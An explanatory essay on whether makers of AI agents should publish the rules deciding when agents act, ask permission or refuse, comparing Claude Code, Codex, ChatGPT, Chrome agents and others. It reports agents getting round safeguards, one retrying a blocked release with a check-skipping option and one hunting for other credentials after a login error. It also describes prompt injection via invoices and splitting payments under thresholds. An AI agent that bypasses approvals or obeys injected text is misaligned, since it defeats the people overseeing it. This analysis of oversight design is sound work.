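# Should the Rules for When an AI Agent Asks Permission Be Published?

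## What a permission rule contains and what publishing it means

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, operates other software, so it can send an email, move a file or pay a bill as well as answer in text. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, a survey of permission systems, define agents as systems that combine language models with ordinary software to run external tools. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, apply stricter criteria to the thirty products they catalogue. Each must work with little supervision, break a broad goal into steps, change things outside the conversation and cope with vague instructions.

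Agents stop to ask because vague instructions can lead to actions with real effects. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a test of when models check with their users, gives the example of someone who tells an agent to clean up the generated files in a Downloads folder. Moving a thumbnail image to the trash, where it stays recoverable for 30 days, is a fair reading of that request, but the request does not clearly cover deleting the image permanently. The software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly based their decisions on scope and risk, and cared whether they could undo an action. An agent that never asks will eventually do something irreversible that its user did not want, but if it asks about every action, it saves the user no work.

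A permission rule specifies in advance whether an agent may act at once, must ask a person first, or may not act at all. The companies that sell agents write many of these rules. Whether they should publish them depends a good deal on which part of a rule they would publish and who could read it.

### Allow, ask, refuse

Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes three kinds of permission rule. Allow rules let a tool run without approval, ask rules prompt the user for approval, and deny rules block the tool. The software checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. A broad deny rule therefore overrides a narrower allow rule. For example, if one rule denies every command for Amazon's cloud service, a second rule that allows a harmless listing command has no effect.

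"Ask" here means to request confirmation, which an agent does by pausing, describing its next action, and waiting for a yes or no. Pochampally separates this from a request for information, which an agent makes when it lacks a fact, such as which of two identically named reports the user means. Permission rules govern only confirmations, such as when an agent asks whether it may delete a report permanently.

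Permission rules also differ from instructions typed to the agent. The software around the model enforces Claude Code's permission rules, whereas an instruction in the user's prompt affects only what the model attempts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who had told her agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued after she told it to stop. Anyone reading a published rule would want to know whether software enforces it or whether it is only an instruction to the model.

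### The parts of a rule

Suppose a small business uses an agent that pays invoices, and the agent's maker ships it with the rule "ask above $200, or if the payee is new". Ordinary accounting software already has similar rules. Sage Intacct's *About AP purchase invoice approvals in Accounts Payable* describes approval criteria that depend on the supplier or the amount. Ramp, which sells invoice-handling agents, advises customers to let small price differences through automatically and send larger ones to a person. Applying even this short rule takes at least five components.

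The rule has an **action class**, a named group of actions that the rules treat alike, which here is paying invoices. Yan gave people without software backgrounds four broader classes: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. A class needs a careful definition because it can be unclear whether, for example, a deposit or a subscription renewal counts as an invoice.

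The **threshold** is $200, the point at which a payment starts to need approval. The sentence doesn't specify whether the limit applies to each invoice, each payee or each day. A threshold can also be a number of events. Claude Code, for instance, goes back to asking the person after its automatic reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

**Exceptions** switch the rule off for particular cases. The maker might let the regular electricity bill through at any amount up to $1,000.

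Applying the rule also requires a **detector**, a model or filter that determines whether a particular action or piece of content falls under a rule. To determine whether a payee is "new", the detector could be a simple lookup by name in the list of past payments, or a model that compares both names and bank details. If a supplier the company has paid for ten years sends an invoice with a changed account number, the lookup would miss the change, but the model would catch it. Another detector might scan the invoice for text meant to manipulate the agent.

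Finally, if a second AI model answers the agent's requests in place of a person, that **reviewer model** needs its own instructions. Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* illustrates what they cover. The reviewer has to work out what an action would do, however the command looks, and then whether the user authorised it. A request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise a batch deletion, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question. The invoice agent's reviewer would need similar guidance on whether "pay whatever came in on Tuesday" covers a bill for $900.

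A maker can publish or withhold each of these separately. It could publish the action class and the threshold but withhold the detector, or explain the detector in full and leave out the threshold. In Anthropic's design, the reviewer's interpretive instructions are the same for every customer, and each customer adds the domains and services it trusts, so the shared instructions can be published without revealing any customer's suppliers. Detectors are harder to publish because a trained model contains no written statement of what it will catch. Its maker can describe it or hand it over for testing, but neither gives a reader as much certainty as a stated threshold such as $200.

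### Four levels of disclosure

Suppose the invoice agent's rule lets it pay known payees up to $200 per invoice, and the usual electricity supplier up to $1,000, without asking. The rest of the rule defines a payee as new if the business has not paid it in the past twelve months or if its bank details have changed.

| Level | Who can read the rule | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Anyone | The $200 limit, the electricity exception and the meaning of "new" |
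| Partial publication | Anyone, in part | The agent asks before some payments, depending on amount and payee; the figures and the test for "new" stay private |
| Restricted disclosure | Auditors, regulators or business customers | The complete rule; the public sees none of it |
| No disclosure | Nobody outside the maker | Users find out what triggers a prompt when one appears |

How much of the rule is disclosed affects who can find its weaknesses. This rule's limit applies per invoice and there is no daily cap, so forty invoices of $199 from a known payee would take $7,960 out of the account without the agent asking permission. Under full publication, the owner can spot the gap and ask for a cap, but a dishonest supplier can spot it too. Under partial publication, the owner knows that some limit exists but can't tell that it is badly designed. Under restricted disclosure, only an auditor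 can find the gap, unless the maker also lets the owner's business see the rule as a customer. With no disclosure, the owner might notice over some weeks that a $240 bill brought up a prompt and a $180 bill did not, and guess the rule from that.

### Who could exploit a known rule

Outsiders such as the dishonest supplier can use a technique specific to agents called prompt injection, which means placing instructions in a web page, file or message in the hope that an agent will read and follow them. An invoice could include, in white text, the claim that the payee is already on the approved list. Anthropic says that an injection against its own product must get past the scan of incoming material and then steer the agent into an action that the reviewer model judges both safe and in line with the user's request. An attacker who had read the reviewer's rules would have a better idea of which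 actions pass.

The user may also be the one who wants a forbidden result. Michael and Roesner point to customer service agents, which serve many people with conflicting aims, any of whom might use the agent as a proxy for malicious ends. In the invoice case, an employee might want to pay a friend's company $900 without the owner looking closely. The employee could split the amount into five invoices of $180. The first would need approval because the payee is new, but the other four would be paid without it.

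An agent can also work around a rule without ill intent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), which covers OpenAI's coding agent Codex, explains that training an agent to complete tasks creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as "just another obstacle to overcome". In one case from Anthropic's log of internal incidents, a safety check stopped a software release, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. In another, an agent searched for other credentials after a login error. An invoice agent under the same pressure might split a $350 bill into two payments to get it paid.

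Keeping the rules from the public does little about this last problem, because an agent encounters its rules as it works. When Claude Code's reviewer blocks an action, the refusal Anthropic sends back to the agent usually names the rule that matched. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar arrangement, in which Codex receives the reason for a denial and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. The case for withholding rules therefore has to rest mainly on concerns about outsiders and users.

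### Approval fatigue and the move to reviewer models

Until recently, a person answered most of these requests. Anthropic's March 2026 post reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts and blamed approval fatigue, the habit of approving requests without reading them because there are too many. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reported a 97.1% approval rate over a week of command-line sessions with Amazon's coding agent.

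An approval rate of 93% or 97% is by itself weak evidence of inattention, because most requests concern harmless commands that a careful reader would also approve. Anthropic's other evidence is stronger. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, so they are capable of saying no. The company also had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers and replace one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command, which 143 of them (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts, which is consistent with fatigue. The exact rates deserve some caution because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and because Anthropic published the result to justify a product change.

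In Yan's experiment, 113 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Those who approved every action individually blocked more of the agent's overreach than those who set standing rules and saw about eleven prompts, so fewer prompts did not make participants more attentive over such a short day.

Many users bypass the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them, and Giri and Raina found that 13.4% of Kiro sessions started with approvals switched off. Inside OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users had pre-approved every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run programs that can do almost anything.

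Because users click yes or turn the checks off, makers have handed the decision to reviewer models. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions by Codex. Of these, 9,280 stay inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer where the agent needs no approval. Without a reviewer model, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person. The reviewer approves 713 and denies seven, and in four of those seven cases the agent finds a safer route, which leaves three interruptions. Anthropic made its reviewer the default for individual and team plans in August 2026. Kiro introduced one in November that approves routine actions, blocks those it judges unsafe and asks the user when unsure. Reviewer models also make mistakes, but they have changed the form that a permission rule takes.

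### Rules as text

An older kind of permission rule is a pattern that software matches against a command. Claude Code still supports these rules, but they are brittle because they match exact text. A rule that requires permission for any command beginning with "git push", which uploads code, misses the same upload if the agent puts an extra option between the two words. A reviewer model instead uses rules written in sentences. Anthropic tells customers that their entries for its reviewer are "prose, not regex" (regex is a formal notation for search patterns), and suggests writing them the way they would describe their company's systems to a new engineer.

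Publishing the rules is practical because a reviewer's instructions are already written in ordinary language that a non-programmer can follow. When a person approved actions by clicking yes, their habits weren't written down, so there was no text to publish. Anthropic includes a command that prints its default rules, and OpenAI keeps its reviewer's policy in a public code repository.

A published rule predicts an agent's behaviour better when it leaves less to the agent's judgment. Pochampally gave three models written policies that determined the right answer, and they scored between 97.3% and 100%. On scenarios that left the agent's authority unclear, rephrasing the question changed how often one model chose to act by 52.5 percentage points. A supplier can be fairly confident about what will happen to a $240 invoice if the rule is "ask above $200", but much less so if it is "ask if the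 payment looks unusual", because the outcome then also depends on which model applies the rule.

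## What agent makers disclose today

Makers disclose the most about their coding agents. Anyone can read the rules that Anthropic's and OpenAI's reviewer models apply to programming work. For agents that browse, shop and send email, these two companies and Google publish lists of types of action, and in some places only a phrase such as "high-impact actions".

### Rules published word for word

In Claude Code's auto mode, a reviewer model answers permission requests instead of the user. Typing `claude auto-mode defaults` prints the rules this model applies. According to Anthropic, the output is four lists in ordinary prose: actions the reviewer must always block, actions it blocks unless the user has asked for them, exceptions, and a description of what it should trust. A user can also print one rule by typing the start of its name, or print the rules with any changes the user or an employer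 has made.

A reader also needs to know which rule wins when two of them match. Anthropic publishes that order too, in four tiers:

1. Hard deny rules block an action whatever the user has said. The built-in one covers data exfiltration, which means sending code, passwords or other private data to an outside destination.
2. Soft deny rules block destructive or risky actions, such as downloading a program and running it straight away, but the next two tiers can override them.
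3. Allow rules make exceptions to the soft deny rules.
4. Explicit user intent clears any soft block that remains, as long as the user's message describes the exact action.

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to tidy up a project, and the agent tries a force push, which overwrites the shared copy of the project's history. The command doesn't match the exfiltration rule, but it does match a soft deny rule. The reviewer blocks it because no exception applies and the programmer never mentioned a force push. If the programmer had written "force-push this branch", the command would have gone through. Anthropic says that "you can force-push" would not have been enough, because it names no branch, and that an approval normally covers one action. If the agent instead tried to send the project's passwords to an outside site, the programmer could not clear the block with any wording, and would have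 to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

In March 2026, Anthropic's default list had more than twenty block rules, sorted into four groups: destroying or leaking data, weakening security (by switching off logging, for instance), trusting things the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. The current documentation lists more than forty blocked actions, many of them very specific. For example, the agent may not merge a code change that no human has approved, print a working password into the conversation, or disable a test that guards a login system.

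Some entries explain how an agent can clear a block. One covers a command that deletes a whole folder but gives the folder's name as a variable, so the reviewer can't tell which folder would be deleted. Anthropic explains that the block clears if the agent repeats the command with the actual path written in. This is full publication in a strong sense, since the reader learns both the rule and how to satisfy it.

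Anthropic has also loosened a rule since March. Its March post gave pushing directly to a project's main branch (the official version of the code) as an example of what the reviewer blocks. Under the current documentation, the agent may push to any branch of the project it is working on, including the main one, although the reviewer still checks what the push contains. Without the published text, users could have discovered this change only by noticing that the reviewer had stopped blocking such pushes.

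Anthropic publishes less about its detectors, though it does print some simple tests. For example, until a customer lists its own production machines, the reviewer treats any machine with "prod" or "production" in its name as sensitive. A reader can tell from this that a production server named "live-01" wouldn't match. But the command prints only the four lists of rules, not the fixed template they fit into, which holds the reviewer's interpretive instructions. Anthropic describes that template in its March post. The scan for prompt injection runs on Anthropic's servers, and the company describes its purpose but not its instructions.

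OpenAI publishes more of this layer. Codex has a reviewer called Auto-review, and OpenAI keeps both its policy and the template around it in Codex's public code repository. OpenAI summarises what the reviewer should block under four headings: sending private data to untrusted destinations, hunting for credentials, weakening security broadly or persistently, and destructive actions with a significant risk of irreversible damage. These overlap heavily with Anthropic's groups, though OpenAI's summary has no separate heading for bypassing review or interfering with colleagues' work.

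The policy also ranks actions by risk. *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on a personal blog, describes four levels: low, medium, high and critical. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can proceed, high-risk ones need sufficient authorisation from the user, and the reviewer always denies critical ones. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* covers only part of this scheme, but it agrees that the reviewer can approve low-risk actions by itself and high-risk ones if the user has authorised them clearly enough.

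Published rules can change quickly. In *Guardian false positive crisis*, Vaughan (2026) reports that OpenAI shipped a new reviewer prompt on July 9, 2026, which led the reviewer to flag ordinary uploads to private repositories as data theft. OpenAI restored the earlier policy four days later. The policy is in a public repository, so readers can check the blog's account by comparing the versions.

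OpenAI documents both Codex's sandbox settings and its Auto-review policy, and a user has to read them together to know when Codex will stop. Auto-review judges only requests to leave the sandbox. Under the default settings that Trębacz and colleagues describe, Codex can edit files and run local commands in its working folder, with no network access. Auto-review therefore normally doesn't check a file deletion inside that folder.

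Many users never chose the permission rules that now apply to them. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026 and later extended the change, so current versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan. The first time this happens, Claude Code shows a notice with a link to the documentation. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its paid individual and team plans. OpenAI has been more cautious about the default. According to OpenAI's *权限* (the Chinese edition of its permissions page), asking the user is always available in its desktop app, and users have to enable Auto-review in the settings before it appears in the menu.

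### What users learn from a denial

A long public list of rules is of limited use to someone who can't tell which rule stopped their work. When Claude Code's reviewer blocks an action, the notice normally includes the rule's name, such as [Data Exfiltration] or [Production Deploy]. The user can then print the rule's full wording. Anthropic also suggests a fix for each kind of denial. If the agent needs a destination throughout the task, the user can add it to the trusted list. For a single action, the user can state their intent in the next message and let the agent retry.

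The names don't always appear. Sometimes the reviewer returns no usable answer, and Claude Code then blocks the action without having judged it unsafe. The text under the blocked command shows whether this happened, so a user who reads it won't waste time rewriting a rule that never matched.

When Codex denies an action, it returns a written reason to the agent. The user can open a list of up to ten recent denials and approve one for a single retry. The reviewer receives that approval as evidence, but can deny the action again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. Codex users therefore get an explanation of the particular case, while Claude Code users get the name of a rule to look up. The name is easier to check against a published text, but an explanation may be more helpful to someone who just wants to continue working.

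Both companies also publish how many denials end unsupervised work. Claude Code stops working unsupervised after three denials in a row or twenty in total, and users can't change these limits. Codex stops work on the user's latest instruction after three denials in a row or ten within the last fifty reviews.

These limits have different effects over a long task. If the reviewer denied every sixth request, Codex would never stop, because no stretch of fifty reviews would contain more than nine denials. Claude Code would return to asking the user at the twentieth denial, on the 120th request. An outsider can work this out only because both companies publish exact figures.

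Claude Code behaves differently when nobody is present to ask, and the published account of this behavior has also changed. In March Anthropic wrote that Claude Code would end such a run once the agent reached the limit. According to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working.

### OpenAI's advice to developers

OpenAI also sells models that operate a browser or desktop through screenshots, mouse clicks and typing. Its guide for developers who build on them contains an unusually clear public list of action classes for everyday computer use. OpenAI sorts actions into three levels:

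- The user should take over for the final step of changing a password, and for getting past a safety barrier such as a browser's warning about an insecure connection.
- The agent should always ask immediately before deleting data, changing sharing settings or account permissions, installing newly downloaded software, solving a CAPTCHA (a test meant to tell humans from bots), sending or posting anything on the user's behalf, confirming a financial transaction, changing system security settings, or taking an action that concerns medical care.
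- Approval in the user's original request can be enough for logging in to a site the user asked to visit, accepting a browser's permission prompt, passing an age check, uploading a file, or moving and renaming files. If that approval is missing or unclear, the agent should ask.

An agent told to "rename these files and delete the duplicates" could rename them without asking again, but should stop to ask before deleting anything. The distinction depends mostly on how hard an action is to undo and whether it affects other people.

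OpenAI also has rules about when the agent should ask. The agent should first finish whatever safe work it can, then explain the action and the risk when it asks. Typing personal data, such as an address or a passport number, into a web form counts as transmitting it, so the agent should ask before it types and not only before it presses "submit", unless the user has already approved that specific use. This is sensible because a website can record what someone types before they submit the form.

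The list leaves some cases open. Suppose a user asks an agent to apply for a job and attach a CV. Uploading a file needs only the original approval, but submitting something that represents the user to a third party always needs a fresh confirmation. The CV also contains contact details. On a cautious reading, the strictest level applies, so the agent should ask before it submits. A developer could plausibly treat the upload as already approved and ask only at the end, or ask twice.

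There is also no amount of money anywhere in the three levels. A $3 parking fee and a $3,000 flight both need confirmation.

This advice is for developers and doesn't describe what any particular product does. OpenAI tells developers to apply the permission rules in their own software as well as in the model's instructions, because that software carries out the clicks and keystrokes. The sample code is stricter than the advice and shows a permission prompt before running every script the model writes. OpenAI warns that a developer who removes that prompt still has to build the controls for each kind of action. Customers of a company that uses these models can't assume it has adopted the three levels, and OpenAI's own consumer products may follow different rules.

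### ChatGPT's own rules

OpenAI names the most serious kinds of action that its consumer agent should confirm with the user, but describes the rest in general terms. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests and safeguards, gives completing a purchase and sending an email as examples of actions that need confirmation. It also reports how often the agent asked before three "critical" kinds of action: editing permissions (on a shared document, for example), sending high-stakes communications, and completing financial transactions. Elsewhere, OpenAI writes that the agent asks before "certain kinds of actions online". OpenAI doesn't define a high-stakes communication, so a user can't tell whether a note to a landlord would count.

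The card is clearer about what the agent should refuse. The agent should not gamble, buy regulated goods, transfer money between financial accounts, or use highly sensitive personal data to make decisions about housing, jobs or credit. The consumer product's rules already differ here from the developer guide, which calls for confirmation of financial transactions in general and has no separate ban on account transfers.

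Another safeguard, watch mode, pauses the agent if the user becomes inactive or moves to another page while the agent is working in a sensitive setting, such as a logged-in bank or email account. OpenAI gives examples of these settings but no complete list of sites. It also describes its automated monitors for prompt injection in general terms, and deliberately leaves out specific attacks and the defences it added in response.

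OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT agent*, gives less detail about the rules than the system card, though ordinary users are more likely to read it. According to the page, the agent asks for confirmation of "high-impact actions" and requires supervision on "certain sites". Some websites are off limits altogether, but the page doesn't name them.

ChatGPT can also act through connected accounts such as email and file storage, which have their own settings. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four options: always ask, read without asking, carry out "low-risk" actions without asking, or carry out all supported actions without asking. The last is available only for some individual apps or accounts.

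The third option depends on what "low-risk" means, and OpenAI doesn't define it. The company does give examples of actions that may need additional review, including sending a message, making a purchase, and creating, editing or deleting a file. These cover a lot of what an agent does with email and files. If creating a file can count as risky, a user who picks the low-risk option can't tell whether ChatGPT will add an event to a calendar without asking. It might also refuse, since OpenAI notes that ChatGPT may deny a higher-risk action instead of showing a prompt.

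These settings also differ from OpenAI's developer guide, which calls for confirmation every time an agent sends something on the user's behalf. ChatGPT offers some users an "Always allow" button for future actions. The button doesn't cover actions that need additional safety review, but OpenAI doesn't publish a complete list of those actions. So a user can't infer ChatGPT's rules from the more detailed guide.

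Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Work And Deprecates Atlas Browser* reported that OpenAI scheduled its Atlas browser to stop working on August 9, 2026, and moved the browser's agent features into ChatGPT and Codex. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI kills Atlas browser, folds it into new ChatGPT Work agent*, the Codex desktop app merged in July into a new ChatGPT app that also includes ordinary chat and a mode for office work. In that app, the settings OpenAI documents for Codex also cover ChatGPT's work with local files and commands, while the looser descriptions of risk cover its actions in connected accounts. Two actions in the same window can therefore fall under rules that OpenAI has disclosed in very different detail.

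### Browser agents from Anthropic and Google

Anthropic publishes less detail about its browser agent than about Claude Code, but it does provide short lists of restrictions. According to its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, the agent may not make purchases, create accounts, handle credit card or identity data, permanently delete files or messages, or trade investments. It needs explicit permission to change permission settings, grant authorisations or enter potentially sensitive information into a website.

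Anthropic writes in the guide that these explicit permissions apply in every mode, but it also describes a "Skip all approvals" mode in which the agent doesn't pause to ask. Taken literally, these statements contradict each other for someone who enters a home address in that mode. Readers can notice such a contradiction when the rules are published, but they can't tell from the text alone which statement matches the software. The guide also mentions websites where the agent needs approval for every action, without naming them.

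Google's auto browse feature lets its Gemini model complete tasks in the Chrome browser. *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* separates actions the user may have to complete from actions that need confirmation. The agent may hand control to the user to finalise a financial transaction, accept terms of service or create an account. It aims to ask before it sends communications, modifies the user's data, submits web forms, schedules events or opens sites with highly sensitive financial or health data.

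Google words all of this cautiously, saying that the agent "may ask" the user to take over and "aims to" ask for confirmation. Both lists are examples, so an action missing from them might still trigger a pause. In the same help article, Google tells users that they are responsible for its agent during a task, including mistakes and unexpected purchases. For these users, a rule that software always enforces differs in practice from one that a model tries to follow.

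Google has disclosed some of the rules for when its Chrome agent asks permission. According to the rules 9to5Google quotes, Chrome checks a site against a fixed list before the agent opens certain banking or medical pages. The agent also has to ask before Chrome signs in with a saved password. For purchases, messages and other consequential actions, Google promises only that the agent "will try to pause" and then either ask permission or have the user do the next step. The site check always gives the same result for the same address, so users could predict it exactly if Google published the list, but Google describes only the kinds of site it covers.

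Google backs up these confirmations with a separate model, the user alignment critic, which vets the agent's actions and can veto any that don't fit the user's goal. Google Cloud explains that the critic receives only metadata describing the proposed action, not the web page that prompted it. As with Anthropic's reviewer, this makes it harder for hostile text on a page to influence the decision. Google discloses how the critic works only in outline, so a user can learn why it exists but not which actions it would veto.

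SecurityWeek reports that Chrome's agent gives users a work log, and that both fixed and model-based checks can trigger a confirmation. A log helps a user reconstruct a task, but that is different from telling the user which rule caused a pause. Google's separate agent, Gemini Spark, has a simpler rule for using the browser. Google says that after the user first connects Spark to Chrome, it asks before every task that involves browsing.

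The three companies treat the same purchase differently. Claude in Chrome isn't allowed to make it. ChatGPT agent can make it after the user confirms. Google's *The new era of browsing* doesn't specify whether Chrome will ask the user to confirm the purchase or to complete it themselves. The companies also differ on account creation. Anthropic forbids it, Google may hand it to the user, and OpenAI's developer guide doesn't list it. Someone who switches agents can't expect the same rules to apply, which is a good practical reason to want the classes in writing.

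### The rest of the market

Outside these three companies, the best broad evidence comes from the 2025 AI Agent Index, for which Staufer and colleagues recorded public information about thirty agents. Eight of the 45 fields for each agent concerned safety: guardrails, sandboxing, risk evaluation, safety tests, outside testing, benchmarks, rewards for reporting bugs, and known incidents. Of these 240 safety fields, 135 had no public information. The share missing was highest for business products (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat agents (44%).

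Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields. Manus and Moonshot AI, two developers of general-purpose agents, had information in only one each.

The figure of 135 counts missing information about safety in general, not unpublished permission rules. The researchers recorded approval requirements separately, under autonomy and control, so a company could publish its complete permission rules and still leave most of the eight safety fields empty. The figure does show that many agent makers disclose little about safety, which makes it less likely that they publish detailed permission rules.

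Staufer and colleagues found only four agents with their own system cards: ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (One of the paper's case studies gives the number as two, but the findings and the project's summary page, AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, list four.) The Gemini tool is for developers, and its safety service can require a confirmation before an action. Most other makers relied on documents about the underlying model. Those documents contain little about permissions, because whether an agent may send an email depends on the product built around the model.

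The Index found that three command-line agents required explicit confirmation for sensitive operations such as editing files and running commands, and that four browser agents required approval only for high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Seven of the thirty products, including Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, had open-source agent frameworks. Anyone can inspect any permission rules in that code, but not rules that a company keeps on its servers or trains into a model.

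At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues contrasted Perplexity's Comet browser with ChatGPT agent, which asked for approval at checkout and similar points. They described Comet as proceeding on its own once a user had given it a task. They found no safety evaluation specific to Comet and no outside testing, although Perplexity had published research on defending against prompt injection. If Comet really had no approval step, Perplexity had little to publish in the way of permission rules, but it could usefully have stated that Comet doesn't ask.

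Business platforms raise a different problem because the business customer writes much of the permission rule. Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets companies build agents that start work when an email arrives or a database changes, and the Index describes these agents as running without human involvement once deployed. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, requires approval by default in its agent builder, but customers can change this default, and agents that start automatically can run without approval. HubSpot can publish its defaults, but only the customer can tell its staff and clients what its agent will do without asking.

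Amazon has no product among the thirty. Its coding agent Kiro gained a reviewer model only in November 2026, well after the Index closed.

The Index also stops at December 31, 2025, before Anthropic and OpenAI released the reviewer models described above, so it understates what those two companies disclose now. The researchers used only public information and did not test the agents. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the thirty sent substantive comments. An empty field means that the researchers found nothing, which does not prove that nothing existed.

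### The products side by side

Across these products, the makers disclose action classes far more readily than detectors. None of the published rules sets a spending threshold like the invoice agent's $200. Claude in Chrome forbids purchases, and OpenAI's developer guide requires confirmation for purchases at any price. The numbers that Anthropic and OpenAI do publish are counts of denials. An undefined term such as "low-risk" might conceal a spending limit, but users can't tell.

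The Comet entry is based on what Staufer and colleagues found at the end of 2025. The other entries are based on the makers' own documents and, for Chrome, also on press reports.

| Product | Action classes public? | Thresholds public? | Detectors public? | Does the user learn which rule applied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | Yes, word for word | Yes: 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total | Partly: rules printed, template and injection scan only described | Usually, by name |
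| Codex Auto-review | Yes, in an open repository | Yes: 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews | Mostly: the reviewer's policy and template are open | The agent receives a reason, and the user can list recent denials |
| OpenAI's developer guide | Yes, in three levels | No amounts; every financial transaction needs confirmation | Left to the developer | The agent should explain the action and the risk |
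| ChatGPT agent | Partly: serious classes named, others general | No amounts given | General description only | The user sees a request to confirm |
| ChatGPT connected apps | Examples only | No: "low-risk" has no definition | General description only | The user sees the app and the proposed action |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes, in short lists | No amounts; purchases forbidden | General description only | The user sees a request for permission |
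| Chrome auto browse | Yes, as examples | No amounts given | Partly: site check and critic described | The user sees a request to confirm and a work log |
| Perplexity Comet | No approval steps found | None found | Some research on injection defences | No approval steps found |

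## The case for publishing the rules in full

*Make The Prompt Public*, an essay by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts how AI will develop, recommends that AI companies publish their system prompts and model specs, and that governments consider requiring this. A system prompt is hidden text that precedes every conversation with a chatbot, and a model spec sets out how a company wants its model to behave. A reviewer model's instructions are also a prompt, and they affect what an agent may do with someone's money and files, so anyone persuaded by the essay has at least as much reason to want permission rules published.

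Supporters of full publication can also draw on two older arguments, one from the design of ciphers and one from law.

### The open design principle

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed six principles for military ciphers. The second is that the theft of a cipher system by the enemy should cause no trouble (Petitcolas, 2023, *Kerckhoffs' Principle*). Only the key has to stay secret, and the third principle requires that it be easy to change, so an army that loses a cipher device can issue new keys and keep using the same design. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put the assumption more bluntly as "the enemy knows the system".

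Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), applied the idea to computers under the name "open design". They held that protection should depend on keys or passwords, not on an attacker's ignorance of the mechanism. Many reviewers can then examine the mechanism without weakening it, and sceptical users can check that it is good enough. The paper's glossary also defines a "prescript", something close to a permission rule, as a rule that people must follow before they get access to something, which gives a person the chance to judge whether the access is needed.

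Under Kerckhoffs' principle, designers should assume that the enemy already knows the system. A maker could do that while keeping its rules private, so the principle doesn't strictly require publication. But it does imply that publishing the rules of a well-designed system should do little harm. A maker that says publication would be dangerous is admitting that its protection depends partly on secrecy.

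### What corresponds to the key

In the invoice agent, the nearest thing to a key is the owner's approval. A dishonest supplier who reads that the owner must approve new payees still needs that approval. The agent's bank credentials are keys in the ordinary sense. If they allow payments only to existing payees, knowing the rules won't help anyone get a new payee paid. A sandbox doesn't depend on secrecy either, since an attacker who knows which folder the agent can write to still can't make it write anywhere else.

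Requiring approval is a weak safeguard in one respect, because tired users approve requests too readily. But they do this whether or not the rules are public.

No secret key protects the $200 threshold, so a known supplier who learns the figure can keep billing $199. A defender of open design would reply that secrecy only hid a bad rule and that the maker should add a daily cap. I think this is mostly right.

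If the cap is $400 a day, even a supplier who has read all the rules can take no more than that before the owner sees a prompt. The owner can decide in advance whether that loss is acceptable.

The analogy fails for detectors. Petitcolas reads Kerckhoffs' second and third principles more generally to mean that every secret is a possible source of failure, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace. A detector's weak spots don't fit this description because nobody chose them or has a complete list of them, and the maker can't replace them overnight as it could a stolen password. Retraining the detector or rewriting its instructions may close some gaps and open others.

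OpenAI's own tests of Auto-review show roughly how large these gaps are. The reviewer denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection cases involving malicious code, stolen secrets or uploads to outsiders, and 90.3% of synthetic cases in which the agent overreached without any attacker. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead it into approving commands. An attacker can run Codex at home, read the reviewer's policy and practice until something gets through, and changing a key wouldn't protect the next victim.

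OpenAI released the reviewer's code anyway. In the same post that admits these failures, Trębacz and colleagues write that they expect useful oversight of agents to require "community scrutiny", along with adversarial testing and repeated changes in real use. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's point about reviewers to a mechanism with known holes. OpenAI is in effect betting that outsiders will help it fix the holes faster than attackers can use them. The post offers no evidence on whether this is happening, and OpenAI has been less open about its consumer agent, whose monitors it describes only in general terms.

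### The argument against secret law

The legal argument for publication is that people bound by rules should be able to read them, which would hold even if publication did nothing for security. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1958) made this argument in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, part of an exchange with H. L. A. Hart about Nazi law. He wrote that there can be "no greater legal monstrosity than a secret statute" and asked whether anyone would seriously want postwar German courts to search Hitler's files for unpublished laws and settle citizens' rights by them.

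An invoice agent is a long way from that, but Fuller also discussed a more ordinary problem. Government agencies give their staff unpublished directions that can seriously affect citizens' rights, though the agencies often believe in good faith that these concern only internal organisation. He added that unpublished instructions to officials could destroy the letter of a published law by imposing an outrageous interpretation on it.

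Publishing only part of a permission rule can mislead customers. Suppose a maker announces that its agent asks before "high-impact" payments, but privately instructs the reviewer model to treat no payment under $5,000 as high-impact. A customer who relied on the announcement would be worse off than one who had read nothing and stayed wary.

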